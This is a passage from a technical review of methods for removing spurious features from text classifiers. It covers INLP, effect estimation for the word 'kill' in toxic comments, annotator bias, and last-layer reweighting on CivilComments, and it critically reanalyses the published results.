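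The opposite failure is removing too much, which happens when the probe uses information that the task needs. A probe is itself a classifier, so it can use a correlated feature that it does not need, as Kumar and colleagues proved. A probe for the token may therefore also give weight to sentiment.

To see the damage in two dimensions, suppose each vector holds one number for the sentiment of the text and one for the token. A perfect probe would use only the second number, but the correlation tilts the learned direction to (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction leaves one number per review, equal to 0.8 times the text number minus 0.6 times the token number.

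| Review | Text | Token | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, token (majority) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Negative, no token (majority) | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Positive, no token (minority) | 1 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Negative, token (minority) | −1 | 1 | −1.4 |

Positive and negative reviews used to be 2 apart on the text number. Positive and negative majority reviews are now only 0.4 apart, so a little noise is enough to misclassify many of them. The token still affects the result, but in the opposite direction. Since the token can be read from the sign of the remaining number in every majority review, a second probe could still predict it well. Another round would remove that number too and leave nothing.

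Real vectors have many more dimensions, so destroying them takes longer. Kumar and colleagues proved that the vectors keep shrinking as long as each new probe finds a direction that earlier rounds have not removed.

The film review results fit this explanation. With INLP, BERT's accuracy was between 50 and 68 percent in every group, and DistilBERT's overall accuracy was 51.1 percent, about the same as guessing. DistilBERT's accuracy in each group also had a standard error of 14 to 19 points, so the retrained last layer may have favoured different labels in different runs. The standard classifier's heavy reliance on the token may have reduced accuracy further, because its vectors may have held little other information about sentiment. Deletion avoids this problem by retraining the whole model.

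INLP sometimes does less damage than this. On the tweets in two dialects, Orgad and Belinkov found that it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for BERT but by 14.2 points for DeBERTa, a similar language model.

Fewer rounds of INLP might be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only one direction, the difference between the average vectors of texts with and without the feature. On word vectors, this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed other relations between words less. Most of INLP's effects appeared after a linear classifier could no longer detect gender.

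*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) adds that the number of rounds INLP needs can change when the same information is expressed in different coordinates, so a large number of rounds is not evidence that a feature occupies many dimensions. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) studies how to hide a feature from linear classifiers while keeping the information the task needs. The paper notes that earlier attempts to keep more of that information let linear classifiers recover some of the feature.

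## The word "kill" in online comments: keeping a feature's estimated effect

Bansal and Sharma's method, Feature Effect Augmentation, estimates how much a feature really changes the label and trains the classifier to give the feature that much influence. Their main test on real text concerns the word "kill" in online comments. "I will kill you" is a threat, while "this tax will kill small shops" is not, so a toxicity classifier should neither ignore the word nor treat it as proof of toxicity.

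### Why some features should keep an effect

The argument builds on Joshi and colleagues, who distinguish two ways a word can become correlated with a label. The word and the label may share a cause. For example, search engines return favourable reviews of famous films, so "Titanic" appears more often in positive reviews although the title expresses no opinion. Or the word may help determine the label, as "not" does when it reverses the meaning of "good". Both can be true of the same word. Crowd workers who wrote sentence pairs for a standard dataset often negated the first sentence when they needed a contradiction, which strengthened the link between "not" and the contradiction label.

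A classifier should therefore ignore "Titanic" but use "not" together with the words around it, which makes "not" harder to test. A tester can replace "Titanic" with another title and check that the prediction stays the same, but replacing "not" should often change the prediction. The tester can instead keep "not" and change the rest of the text, but the new text can be difficult for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. It classified 93.6 percent of such pairs correctly in its ordinary test data, but only 56.2 percent in a purpose-built test set, which also tested constructions that were rare in its training data.

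Joshi and colleagues suggest training models to match each feature's probability of necessity and sufficiency in the real data, which would require collecting texts in which only that feature changes. Feature Effect Augmentation creates such texts automatically and uses an estimate to label them.

### Estimating the effect of a word

The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect, a term from statistics. The "treatment" T is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, X is the rest of the text, and Y is the label, with 1 for toxic. The effect is

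τ = average over texts of [ P(Y = 1 | X, word switched on) − P(Y = 1 | X, word switched off) ]

The plain correlation between "kill" and toxicity is usually larger than this effect, because the word tends to appear in comments that would be hostile even without it. An invented set of 2,000 comments shows the difference.

| | With "kill" | Of these, toxic | Without "kill" | Of these, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
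| Violent subject | 900 | 675 (75%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Calm subject | 100 | 35 (35%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| All comments | 1,000 | 710 (71%) | 1,000 | 240 (24%) |

For either subject, the word raises the toxic share by 15 points, so that is its effect. Comparing the totals gives 47 points.

The simplest approach is the direct estimate. It trains a classifier g, scores every comment with and without the word, and averages the differences:

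direct = (1/n) · Σ [ g(Xᵢ, 1) − g(Xᵢ, 0) ]

This works if g has learned how toxic each kind of comment is. But standard training may lead g to use "kill" as a sign of a violent subject. A classifier that used only the word would give an estimate of 47 points.

The propensity approach gives more weight to comments that use the word where it is unusual, or lack it where it is common. The propensity e(X) is the probability that a comment with the remaining text X contains the word. The weight α is 1/e(X) for a comment with the word and −1/(1 − e(X)) for one without it, and the average of α · Y is the effect. In the example, "kill" occurs in 90 percent of comments on violent subjects and 10 percent of those on calm ones, so the estimate is

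(675/0.9 + 35/0.1 − 60/0.1 − 180/0.9) / 2,000 = 0.15

which is correct. The trouble starts when a word almost never occurs in some contexts. If 1 percent of comments about weddings contain "kill", each of those has a weight of 100. If the model puts the propensity at 0.5 percent, the weight doubles to 200, and a handful of comments can dominate the average. Where the word never occurs, the data offer nothing to compare.

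Bansal and Sharma therefore use a Riesz estimator, which learns the weights directly and avoids dividing by an estimated probability. They add a second output to the language model and train it to minimise the average of

α(X, T)² − 2 · [ α(X, 1) − α(X, 0) ]

This relies on the Riesz representation theorem, which guarantees a weighting function α₀ such that the average of α₀ · f equals the average of f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) for any suitable function f. Substituting α for f shows that minimising the expression also minimises the average squared distance between α and α₀, even though α₀ is unknown.

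The last step uses the weights to correct the direct estimate for the classifier's errors:

τ̂ = direct + (1/n) · Σ αᵢ · (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ, Tᵢ))

In the invented example, a classifier that looks only for the word "kill" predicts a toxicity of 71 percent for every comment that contains it and 24 percent for every other comment. The direct estimate of the word's effect is the difference, 47 points. The classifier's weighted errors give a correction of −32 points, which lowers the estimate to the true effect of 15 points.

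The weights the model learned on real comments follow the expected pattern. A comment about terrorists killed in combat, where the word "kill" is unsurprising, had a weight of 1.7. A comment about driving into crowds did not contain the word despite its violent subject. Its weight was −4.5, compared with −0.6 for a complaint about someone tiresome.

Since nobody knows the true effect of "kill", Bansal and Sharma tested the estimators on comments to which they had added an artificial word with a known effect. They placed it mostly in comments that already looked toxic, with exceptions in 1, 5 or 10 percent of cases. The Riesz estimator had the lowest average error in 15 of 18 combinations of effect size, share of exceptions and language model. For BERT, with a true effect of 50 points and 5 percent exceptions, its average error was 1.5 points, compared with 17.4 for the direct estimate and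 31.4 for the propensity estimate. It was less reliable when exceptions were rare, with an error of 15.6 points for DistilBERT at 1 percent exceptions.

The Riesz estimate for "kill" was 16 points with BERT and 15 with DistilBERT, slightly below the direct estimates of 18 and 19. For the high-rating token in film reviews, the Riesz estimate was 53 points with BERT, compared with a direct estimate of 72.

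### Labelling the altered copies

The method then copies each training comment, adding or removing only the word "kill", and labels the copies to match the word's estimated effect, τ. Adding "kill" should raise the toxic share by τ. To achieve this, the method keeps the toxic labels and changes a random fraction τ/p of the copies' non-toxic labels to toxic, where p is the non-toxic share of comments without the word. For example, if τ is 0.15 and p is 0.60, the method changes a quarter of the non-toxic labels, which raises the toxic share from 40 to 55 percent.

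When the method removes "kill", non-toxic comments keep their label and some toxic ones become non-toxic. If a share q of the comments with the word is toxic, relabelling a fraction η of the toxic ones lowers the toxic share by η · q. This reduction should equal τ, so η = τ/q. With τ = 0.15 and q = 0.80, η is about 19 percent, and the toxic share falls from 80 to 65 percent. The appendix to Bansal and Sharma's paper gives τ/p here too, which appears to be a slip. With these numbers, using τ/p would relabel a quarter of the toxic comments and lower the toxic share by 20 points instead of 15.

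Joshi and colleagues use a word's probability of sufficiency and its probability of necessity. For "kill", these equal τ/p and τ/q, respectively, if adding the word never makes a toxic comment harmless and its effect is the same in both sets of comments.

The relabelling is random and does not distinguish threats from harmless idioms, but it mainly changes the predicted labels of unclear comments. Suppose a comment without "kill" has a 40 percent probability of being toxic. Adding the word turns a quarter of the remaining 60 percent toxic, which raises the probability to 55 percent and changes the predicted label. A clearly harmless comment goes from 0 to 25 percent and remains non-toxic. Similarly, a rating of "8/10" in a film review should ideally decide only the ambiguous cases.

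Finally, the classifier trains on the original comments and the copies together:

loss = average loss on originals + λ · average loss on copies

Bansal and Sharma set λ to 0.1, so the copies count for a tenth as much as the originals. They also describe a version that uses no relabelled copies and instead penalises the classifier when the word's influence on its output differs from τ, but they report results only for the version with copies. A developer can replace the estimate with another value, such as zero if fairness requires that the word have no influence.

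### Results for "kill"

To strengthen the correlation between "kill" and toxicity, Bansal and Sharma removed 95 percent of the comments that contained the word and that a preliminary classifier had judged non-toxic. They also removed 90 percent of the comments without the word. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Non-toxic, no "kill" | Non-toxic, "kill" | Toxic, no "kill" | Toxic, "kill" | Overall | Average-group |
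|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.72 | 5.80 | 81.72 | 96.72 | 79.38 | 65.24 |
| Effect kept | 78.80 | 10.14 | 80.34 | 95.73 | 79.66 | 66.25 |
| Effect set to zero | 78.25 | 11.59 | 79.43 | 94.25 | 78.87 | 65.88 |
| Deletion | 75.63 | 15.22 | 83.10 | 90.15 | 78.40 | 66.02 |
| Product of experts | 79.02 | 10.14 | 79.43 | 95.24 | 79.30 | 65.96 |
| Subsampling | 73.99 | 28.26 | 83.45 | 84.40 | 77.25 | 67.52 |
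| Group DRO | 78.14 | 44.93 | 73.45 | 71.92 | 73.22 | 67.11 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that keeping the effect gives the best trade-off between overall and average-group accuracy. The method has the highest overall accuracy, and its average-group accuracy is one percentage point higher than standard training's. But it still misclassifies about 90 percent of the harmless comments that contain "kill".

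These percentages are based on few comments. Group sizes of 305, 46, 290 and 203, in column order, reproduce every overall accuracy in the table, although they add up to 844 and the paper's appendix gives a test set of about 2,000. With these group sizes, keeping the effect corrected two of the 46 harmless comments with "kill" and misclassified two more of the 203 toxic comments with the word. The net gain of about two comments therefore came entirely from comments without "kill". It raised overall accuracy by 0.28 points, about the same as the standard error across runs.

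Group DRO changed far more. It corrected 18 harmless comments with "kill" but missed 50 more toxic ones. Its accuracy on comments with the word would equal that of standard training if 39 percent of them were harmless, but only 18 percent are in the inferred test set. That share is artificially low because Bansal and Sharma had removed most of the harmless-looking comments with "kill". On a real news site, the share could be high enough to favour a stronger correction. The break-even figure would probably change too, because the removed comments are likely to be easier to classify.

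The same selection helps explain why the classifier trained with deletion got only 15 percent of the harmless comments right. Deletion removed "kill" from its input, so the word could not have misled it directly. The preliminary classifier had classified most of the harmless comments that survived the selection as toxic. The rest of their text probably misleads other classifiers too, and correcting the influence of one word cannot fix that.

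The low weight on the copies also limits the method. Suppose a classifier's only input was whether "kill" was present, and the training data had the same mix as the inferred test set. Among the original comments with the word, 82 percent would be toxic. Adding the copies at a tenth of the weight would lower this to about 78 percent, or to 75 percent with the effect set to zero. In both cases, the classifier would still label every comment with "kill" as toxic. Setting the effect to zero is therefore much weaker than removing the word. This makes the 0.8-point difference in overall accuracy between the two versions poor evidence for Bansal and Sharma's view that full removal does harm. Deletion is a more direct test, and it lowered accuracy by one point compared with standard training.

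The ranking of the methods also depends on the language model. With DistilBERT, product of experts had higher overall accuracy (79.9 against 79.4 percent) and average-group accuracy (67.6 against 66.4 percent) than the version that keeps the estimated effect.

### Results for an artificial word

Bansal and Sharma also trained classifiers on comments with the artificial word, setting its effect at 50 points and the share of exceptions at 5 percent. A comment kept its original label if it was toxic and contained the word, or if it was non-toxic and did not contain it. They chose the label of every other comment at random, with equal odds of toxic and non-toxic.

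A classifier that follows the artificial word alone gets about 88 percent of these comments right overall. It is right on every majority comment and wrong on every minority one, so its average-group accuracy is 50 percent. Of the trained classifiers in the table, only the one trained without the word differed much from this rule:

| Method (BERT) | Overall | Average-group |
|---|---|---|
| Following the word alone | 87.94 | 50.00 |
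| Standard training | 87.77 | 51.00 |
| Effect kept | 87.62 | 52.39 |
| Effect set to zero | 87.01 | 51.95 |
| Deletion | 82.80 | 61.23 |

Bansal and Sharma see the result for the kept effect as a good trade-off, but the dataset leaves no room to improve overall accuracy. Following the word is always right when it agrees with the original label. When they disagree, the label is random, so no classifier can be expected to get more than half of those comments right. The minority groups consist entirely of comments whose random label went against the word. An overall accuracy near 88 percent therefore shows only that a classifier has learned to follow the word or something equally predictive.

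### Results for film reviews

The method did better on the film reviews with numeric ratings. With BERT, keeping the effect gave 89.38 percent overall accuracy and 63.36 percent average-group accuracy, compared with 88.98 and 56.25 percent for standard training. Setting the effect to zero gave 89.33 and 68.00 percent.

With the group sizes inferred earlier, keeping the effect corrected 23 of the 140 minority reviews and lost 19 of the 1,028 majority reviews. Setting the effect to zero corrected 37 and lost 33. The break-even minority shares are about 10 and 11 percent, just below the actual share of 12 percent. They were between 23 and 27 percent for deletion, subsampling and Group DRO, which corrected more minority reviews. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because it lost far fewer majority reviews for each minority review it corrected.

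Most minority errors remained, however. The classifier misclassified 69 percent of minority reviews when it kept the effect and 59 percent when the effect was set to zero. Bansal and Sharma's table caption says that both versions had the highest average-group accuracy, but they had the highest overall accuracy instead. Deletion (76.8 percent), subsampling (74.2 percent) and Group DRO (73.4 percent) all had higher average-group accuracy.

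These results also give little support to the idea that the estimated effect is the right one to enforce. With BERT, setting the effect to zero gave almost five points higher average-group accuracy than keeping it, with nearly the same overall accuracy. The trade-off was clearer with DistilBERT. Keeping the effect gave 90.2 percent overall accuracy and 67.3 percent average-group accuracy, while setting it to zero gave 88.4 and 72.4 percent.

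Bansal and Sharma suggest that developers could adjust the enforced effect to choose a balance between the groups. If this works, average-group accuracy should rise steadily as the effect falls. With BERT, accuracy was 63.4 percent at the Riesz estimate of 53 points, 71.2 percent at a propensity estimate averaging 45 points, and 68.0 percent at zero. Standard errors of almost two points make the exact order uncertain, but these results do not show that adjusting the effect reliably controls the balance.

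### How far to trust the estimates

In a follow-up, *CausalSent: Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) tried to improve the estimates for film reviews. They added an irrelevant word, such as "asparagus", to half of the reviews and changed some labels to give the word an effect of −50, −25, 25 or 50 points. Their estimates averaged −47, −27, 27 and 47 points, respectively. The typical error was 10 to 22 percent of the true effect, which they compare with 31 to 59 percent in Bansal and Sharma's hardest setting.

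That comparison overstates the improvement. The errors of 31 to 59 percent are for DistilBERT, which Frees and Pollack also used, but with BERT the errors in the same setting were 2 to 27 percent. More importantly, Frees and Pollack added their word to reviews at random, so it had no connection with the rest of the text. Subtracting the share of positive reviews among those without the word from the share among those with it would have given the right answer. Bansal and Sharma put their artificial word mostly in comments that looked toxic, which is the situation the Riesz estimator is meant to handle.

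The estimates also depended on the model's design. When Frees and Pollack replaced the simple linear layer that predicts sentiment with a small neural network, the estimate for a true effect of 50 points fell to 3. When they let training adjust the language model itself, some estimates exceeded 100 points, which is impossible. On CivilComments, their model overestimated known effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

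Frees and Pollack then estimated the effect of "love". Reviews containing it are 18.4 points more likely to be positive, but the estimated effect was only 2.9 points. This is plausible, since many reviews use the word to describe characters falling in love. But the training procedure behind this estimate had average errors of 5 to 13 points on the artificial words, so the true effect could be zero or several times larger. They did not test whether better estimates lead to better debiasing.

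More generally, an estimator has to account for everything else in the text that is correlated with the word and affects the label. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes the error from leaving something out as omitted variable bias. For example, if the model's representation of the rest of the text doesn't capture a hostile tone, the estimated effect of the word will include the effect of the tone.

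In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) measured how large such errors can become. They wrote artificial sentences containing a feature with no effect on the label and varied how often it agreed with a second factor that did affect the label. As agreement rose from 50 percent (no correlation) to 99 percent, the Riesz estimate of the feature's effect rose from 0 to 15 points. When the data did not record the second factor, the estimate rose from 6 to 70 points. In tweets, the estimated effect of the writer's race on the sentiment label also rose with the correlation, from 2 to 37 points, although they expected the true effect to be zero.

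They argue that a method can tolerate such errors if it gets the order of the effects right. In a simplified version of their method, the penalty on each feature is 1 divided by its estimated effect, so estimates of 30 points for a genuine feature and 10 for a spurious one give penalties of 3.3 and 10. They prove that, for a linear classifier with one feature of each kind, a strong enough penalty removes all reliance on the spurious feature as long as its estimated effect is smaller than the genuine feature's. On the tweets, the full method depended less on race than any competing method, but its average-group accuracy was about the same as standard training's.

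### Effects measured from biased labels

Bansal and Sharma also estimated the effects of other words in CivilComments, after balancing the data so that half of the comments were toxic.

| Word | Estimated effect in points | Toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 22.3 | 66% |
| racist | 14.6 | 75% |
| black | 12.9 | 69% |
| white | 9.9 | 67% |
| hate | 5.8 | 68% |
| you're | 2.0 | 58% |
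| president | 0.2 | 55% |
| guys | 0.1 | 58% |

Comments containing "guys" are toxic more often than average, but the estimate suggests that the word itself has no effect, which a plain count could not show. The result for "gay" is more troubling, because its estimated effect is larger than that of "racist" or "hate". Bansal and Sharma suggest that this may reflect annotator bias, meaning that the people who labelled the comments judged some of them toxic merely because they mentioned gay people.

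If so, the word does affect the labels, but a classifier should not learn that effect, because keeping it would train the classifier to reproduce the annotators' prejudice. Test accuracy would not reveal the problem if annotators with the same bias had labelled the test comments. The order of the effects would also be wrong, so the guarantee for the simplified linear classifier would not apply.

The high estimate for "gay" has other possible explanations. Some comments use the word as an insult, and there it should count toward toxicity. The estimator may also have failed to separate the word from the hostile language around it, as happened with race in the tweets. The low estimate for "hate" is also ambiguous, because comments with that word may contain insults that make them toxic without it.

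Research on annotators confirms that labels depend on who assigns them, but does not point to a simple bias against comments about gay people. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups of raters label 25,500 comments from CivilComments: one that identified as LGBTQ, one that identified as African American, and a control group that identified as neither. The LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the control group to call a comment toxic. One would expect the opposite if only outsiders exaggerated the toxicity of comments about gay people, but this average covers comments on all subjects. Where the LGBTQ and control groups disagreed strongly, 71 percent of the comments mentioned an identity, compared with 49 percent where they agreed exactly. The control group also called more of these disputed comments toxic, 6.6 percent against the LGBTQ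 group's 5.3 percent.

In *ModelCitizens*, people inside and outside the group a post was about disagreed on the toxicity of 27.5 percent of the machine-generated posts. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, so a correction that assumed outsiders were always too strict would make some labels worse.

Labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (correlation −0.51). Annotators from the targeted group may also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), members of targeted groups labeled posts containing slurs that some members have reclaimed. Their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale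 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study had only 21 annotators, but agreement this low makes it doubtful that such a word has a single true effect to estimate.

Bansal and Sharma allow for biased labels by letting developers set an effect to zero, and they propose combining their method with corrected labels in future. Developers still have to decide which effects are legitimate, and they cannot do so from an effect estimated on existing labels. Experiments on annotators can provide better evidence. Sabadin and colleagues describe one in which annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning that its author probably wrote in African American English. Since the tweet was the same, the difference came from the annotators' judgement.

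## Identity mentions in the CivilComments benchmark

Bansal and Sharma removed most of the harmless comments with "kill" before testing, so their results do not show how debiasing performs on an ordinary mix of comments. The standard benchmark for testing this is the version of CivilComments in WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets for testing classifiers under changing conditions. The spurious features in CivilComments are mentions of social identities. Its test set has more than 130,000 comments, so its group accuracies are far more precise than those for the film reviews.

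### The comments and their groups

The benchmark has about 269,000 training comments. Each has a toxic or non-toxic label and annotations showing which, if any, of eight identities it mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups. The groups overlap, since a toxic comment about Black women belongs to both the toxic "Black" group and the toxic "female" group. A comment that mentions no identity belongs to none of the groups.

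Some researchers merge the identities into a single feature, which gives four groups that do not overlap. Hill and colleagues list their sizes:

| Group | Training comments | Share of training data | Test comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity (majority) | 148,186 | 55.1% | 74,780 |
| Non-toxic, identity (minority) | 90,337 | 33.6% | 43,778 |
| Toxic, no identity (minority) | 12,731 | 4.7% | 6,455 |
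| Toxic, identity (majority) | 17,784 | 6.6% | 8,769 |

In the training data, comments that mention an identity are about twice as likely to be toxic as other comments (16.4 percent compared with 7.9 percent), but most of them are still non-toxic. This correlation is much weaker than the one between ratings and sentiment in the film reviews. A classifier whose only input was whether a comment mentions an identity would be most accurate if it labeled every comment non-toxic, which would be correct for 88.6 percent of the test set.

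An overall accuracy of 89 percent is therefore unimpressive on this benchmark. The imbalance also affects which group has the lowest accuracy. In the *UNMASK* experiments, BERT with standard training did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians. These comments belong to a majority group in the merged table, where a learned link between identity and toxicity should help. The low accuracy is probably due more to the scarcity of toxic comments, which makes "non-toxic" the safer guess when the classifier is unsure. To raise worst-group accuracy on this benchmark, a method mainly has to catch more toxic comments, though researchers often use it to study how to avoid flagging harmless comments about gay or Black people instead.

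### Refitting only the last layer

One of the most successful methods on this benchmark is deep feature reweighting, which changes only the last layer of a trained classifier:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that each comment x always produces the same vector h(x).
3. Collect a smaller set of comments with equal numbers from every group.
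4. Fit a new last layer to the vectors of these comments.

The last step is an ordinary logistic regression. With the version of the penalty used in *UNMASK*, it minimises

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(σ(w · h(xᵢ) + b), yᵢ) + λ · ‖w‖²

where n is the number of balanced comments, w and b are the last layer's weights and constant, σ turns a score into a probability, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

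The method assumes that the network has already learned both legitimate and spurious features through standard training. Zhang (2025) explains in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* that the last layer then gives too much weight to the spurious ones. In balanced data, identity mentions no longer help to predict the label, so a new last layer trained on that data should give them little weight.

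Refitting only the last layer takes little compute. BERT has about 110 million parameters, but its last layer has only about 1,500 when there are two labels. A developer can compute that layer's input vectors once and reuse them in every fitting step. The method needs group labels only for the balanced set. Hill and colleagues draw this set from half of the validation data, or about 22,600 comments. They cut each of the four merged groups to the size of the smallest, which leaves roughly 4,200 comments, less than 2 percent of the number used to train the network.

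Refitting only the last layer can also lose less accuracy than subsampling the full training set, because the network still learns its vectors from all 269,000 comments and only the last layer is fitted to the small set. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority comments between 0.05 and 1. On CivilComments, refitting the last layer at a given ratio produced almost the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio.

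They first suspected that a layer fitted to unseen examples might classify minority groups more accurately because the network squeezes all training examples of a class into nearly the same vector. They found no sign of such squeezing within the usual length of training, which left group balance as the main explanation.

Balancing the groups also raises the share of toxic comments from 11 percent to 50 percent. If toxic and non-toxic comments otherwise stay the same, this multiplies the odds that any given comment is toxic by 7.8. A comment with an original probability of 20 percent ends up at 66 percent, so the classifier labels it toxic. In effect, the classification threshold drops from 50 to about 11 percent. The refitted layer may therefore catch more toxic comments even if it relies on identity mentions as much as before.

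### Finding the groups automatically

Deep feature reweighting normally requires people to mark which comments mention which identities. The pipeline in *UNMASK* replaces these annotations with rules that a program can run. It works in five stages:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads small batches of comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for any word on a list.
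2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for faulty rules, and GPT-4o rewrites them. The pipeline also merges rules that describe the same pattern and match largely the same comments.
3. Statistical tests keep rules that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the rule matches.
4. Further tests check whether the classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping the label the same, and the pipeline measures how much the predicted probability of "toxic" falls.
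5. The surviving rules divide the training comments into groups, and the pipeline refits the last layer on equal numbers from each.

For comparison, the odds ratio for any identity mention is about 2.3 in the merged table, well above the minimum.

On CivilComments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns, of which 223 remained after checking and merging. The pipeline selected the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision. Six contained identity terms and together covered all eight identities except male and female. A seventh concerned racism and sexism. The other three were insults such as "idiot", interjections, and frequent use of "you".

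BERT appeared to use all ten. Removing religious terms lowered its average predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49, and removing insults lowered it by 67. A human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 rewritten comments kept their original label, so few of these drops reflect a real change in toxicity.

The drops still overstate the effect of individual patterns. When a comment matched several rules, GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns at once. The 43-point drop for religious terms may therefore include the effect of deleting "idiot" from the same comments. In a stricter test that removed only one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect, which left nine significant patterns for BERT.

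The nine patterns are also probably not all spurious. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, even if "idiot" is sometimes harmless. The tests show that a pattern predicts the label and that the classifier uses it, but a genuine feature would pass both tests. Someone still has to judge which patterns the classifier should ignore, as Eisenstein argued.

### Worst-group accuracy rises and overall accuracy falls

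The table shows worst-group accuracy over the 16 groups, averaged over three runs. All the debiasing methods used the discovered patterns, and for RoBERTa they used all ten.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced groups | 71.84% | 72.12% |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 67.03% | 71.78% |
| Embedding regularisation (SCER) | 67.06% | 67.57% |
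| Product of experts | 65.96% | 64.88% |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | 65.41% | 64.55% |

SCER, the method of Park and colleagues, compares the average vectors of the groups. It uses differences between groups with the same label to define a spurious direction, and differences between labels for the same feature value to define a core direction. Training then penalises the last layer for aligning with the spurious direction and rewards it for aligning with the core direction. LEACE resembles INLP but erases the features from the vectors in a single step.

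Refitting the last layer gave the best result for both models. With BERT, it beat retraining the whole network on the same groups by almost five points, though the results of full retraining varied considerably between runs. The paper suggests that the network already separates toxic from non-toxic comments well, so a new last layer is enough.

This does not hold for every task. On sentence pairs, refitting the last layer of BERT lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1 to 37.9 percent, while product of experts raised it to 71.3 percent. The misleading patterns in these pairs involve both sentences and point to three different labels. One proposed explanation is that a single layer on top of frozen vectors is too limited to correct them.

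In 2023, deep feature reweighting with hand-labelled groups reached 70.1 percent on CivilComments, and *UNMASK* presents its 71.8 percent as a match. The figures are not directly comparable because the earlier study merged the identities into one feature. This gave it a group for toxic comments that mention no identity, which the 16-group version leaves out. It also meant that the study could not detect low accuracy for a particular identity. The result still suggests that automatic rules can replace annotations at little expense. For sentence pairs, discovering the patterns and generating the edited texts cost less than ten dollars in language model fees.

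The improvement for BERT came with a drop in overall accuracy from 92.59 to 90.99 percent, or about 2,140 more errors on the test set. If the share of toxic comments caught rose in every group by 12.9 points, the gain in worst-group accuracy, then the classifier caught roughly 1,960 more toxic comments and wrongly flagged roughly 4,100 more harmless ones. The change would be worthwhile only if missing a toxic comment is at least twice as bad as flagging a harmless one. Other toxic groups probably gained less than the worst one, which would make the ratio less favourable.

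### How much of the gain depends on identity

A comparison with simpler ways of finding patterns helps separate the two effects of balancing. Each row uses BERT and refits the last layer the same way, so the rows differ only in the patterns that define the groups.

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 58.97% | 92.59% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.80% | 90.44% |
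| Associated words, after statistical tests | 68.19% | 90.51% |
| Language model, without statistical tests | 65.10% | 89.71% |
| Full pipeline | 71.84% | 90.99% |

The ten words in the second row were all insults. Groups based on them contain no direct information about identity, yet worst-group accuracy rose by almost six points, and by nine points when the candidate words also had to pass the statistical tests. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making toxic comments more common in the data for the last layer. The results in the second and fourth rows varied by four to seven points between runs, so their exact order means little.

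The full pipeline had the highest worst-group accuracy and the smallest loss in overall accuracy of the four. Better patterns seem to matter, but the experiment doesn't show how much. That would require measuring the effect of class balance alone, by refitting the last layer on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with no other patterns.

Hill and colleagues made such comparisons and found that balancing only the labels often recovers much of the benefit. When they held the toxic share fixed and varied the balance between minority and majority groups, the overall accuracy of the refitted classifiers barely changed. This fits the idea that the loss in the table comes mostly from the change in the toxic share, and it agrees with Seo and Han's finding that adjusting the threshold narrows the gap between standard training and debiasing on this dataset.

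Checking whether the classifier uses a pattern added little measurable benefit. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 70.67 percent with all ten patterns and 71.84 percent with only the nine that passed the stricter test, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### False alarms exchanged for missed toxicity

The ranking changed when the patterns were used as input to product of experts, in which a weak model learns the shortcut so that the main model relies on it less. Worst-group accuracy was 65.96 percent with the full pipeline's patterns and 69.34 percent with the ten insults.

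The classifier trained with the paper's patterns was more accurate than the average of three simpler versions on all eight non-toxic identity groups, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, and less accurate on all eight toxic ones, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Two of the simpler versions were based on word statistics and one on the language model's unfiltered suggestions. The gains were largest for non-toxic comments that mention Black or LGBTQ people.

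Khani and Liang's placeholder produced the same trade-off for comments containing "gay". If identity mentions add less to the toxicity score, some harmless comments drop below the threshold, but so do some toxic ones. Lowering toxicity scores for all comments would change accuracy in the same direction as observed in each of the 16 groups, but it would not by itself explain why the gains were largest for two identities whose mention often causes false alarms.

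Whether the exchange counts as an improvement depends on the measure. In the training data, 164 of every 1,000 comments that mention an identity are toxic. If accuracy rises by 3 points on the harmless comments and falls by 3 points on the toxic ones, then for every 1,000 such comments the classifier makes 25 fewer false alarms and misses 5 more toxic comments. Overall accuracy rises by 2 points and average-group accuracy stays the same. Worst-group accuracy falls by 3 points if a toxic group had the lowest accuracy.

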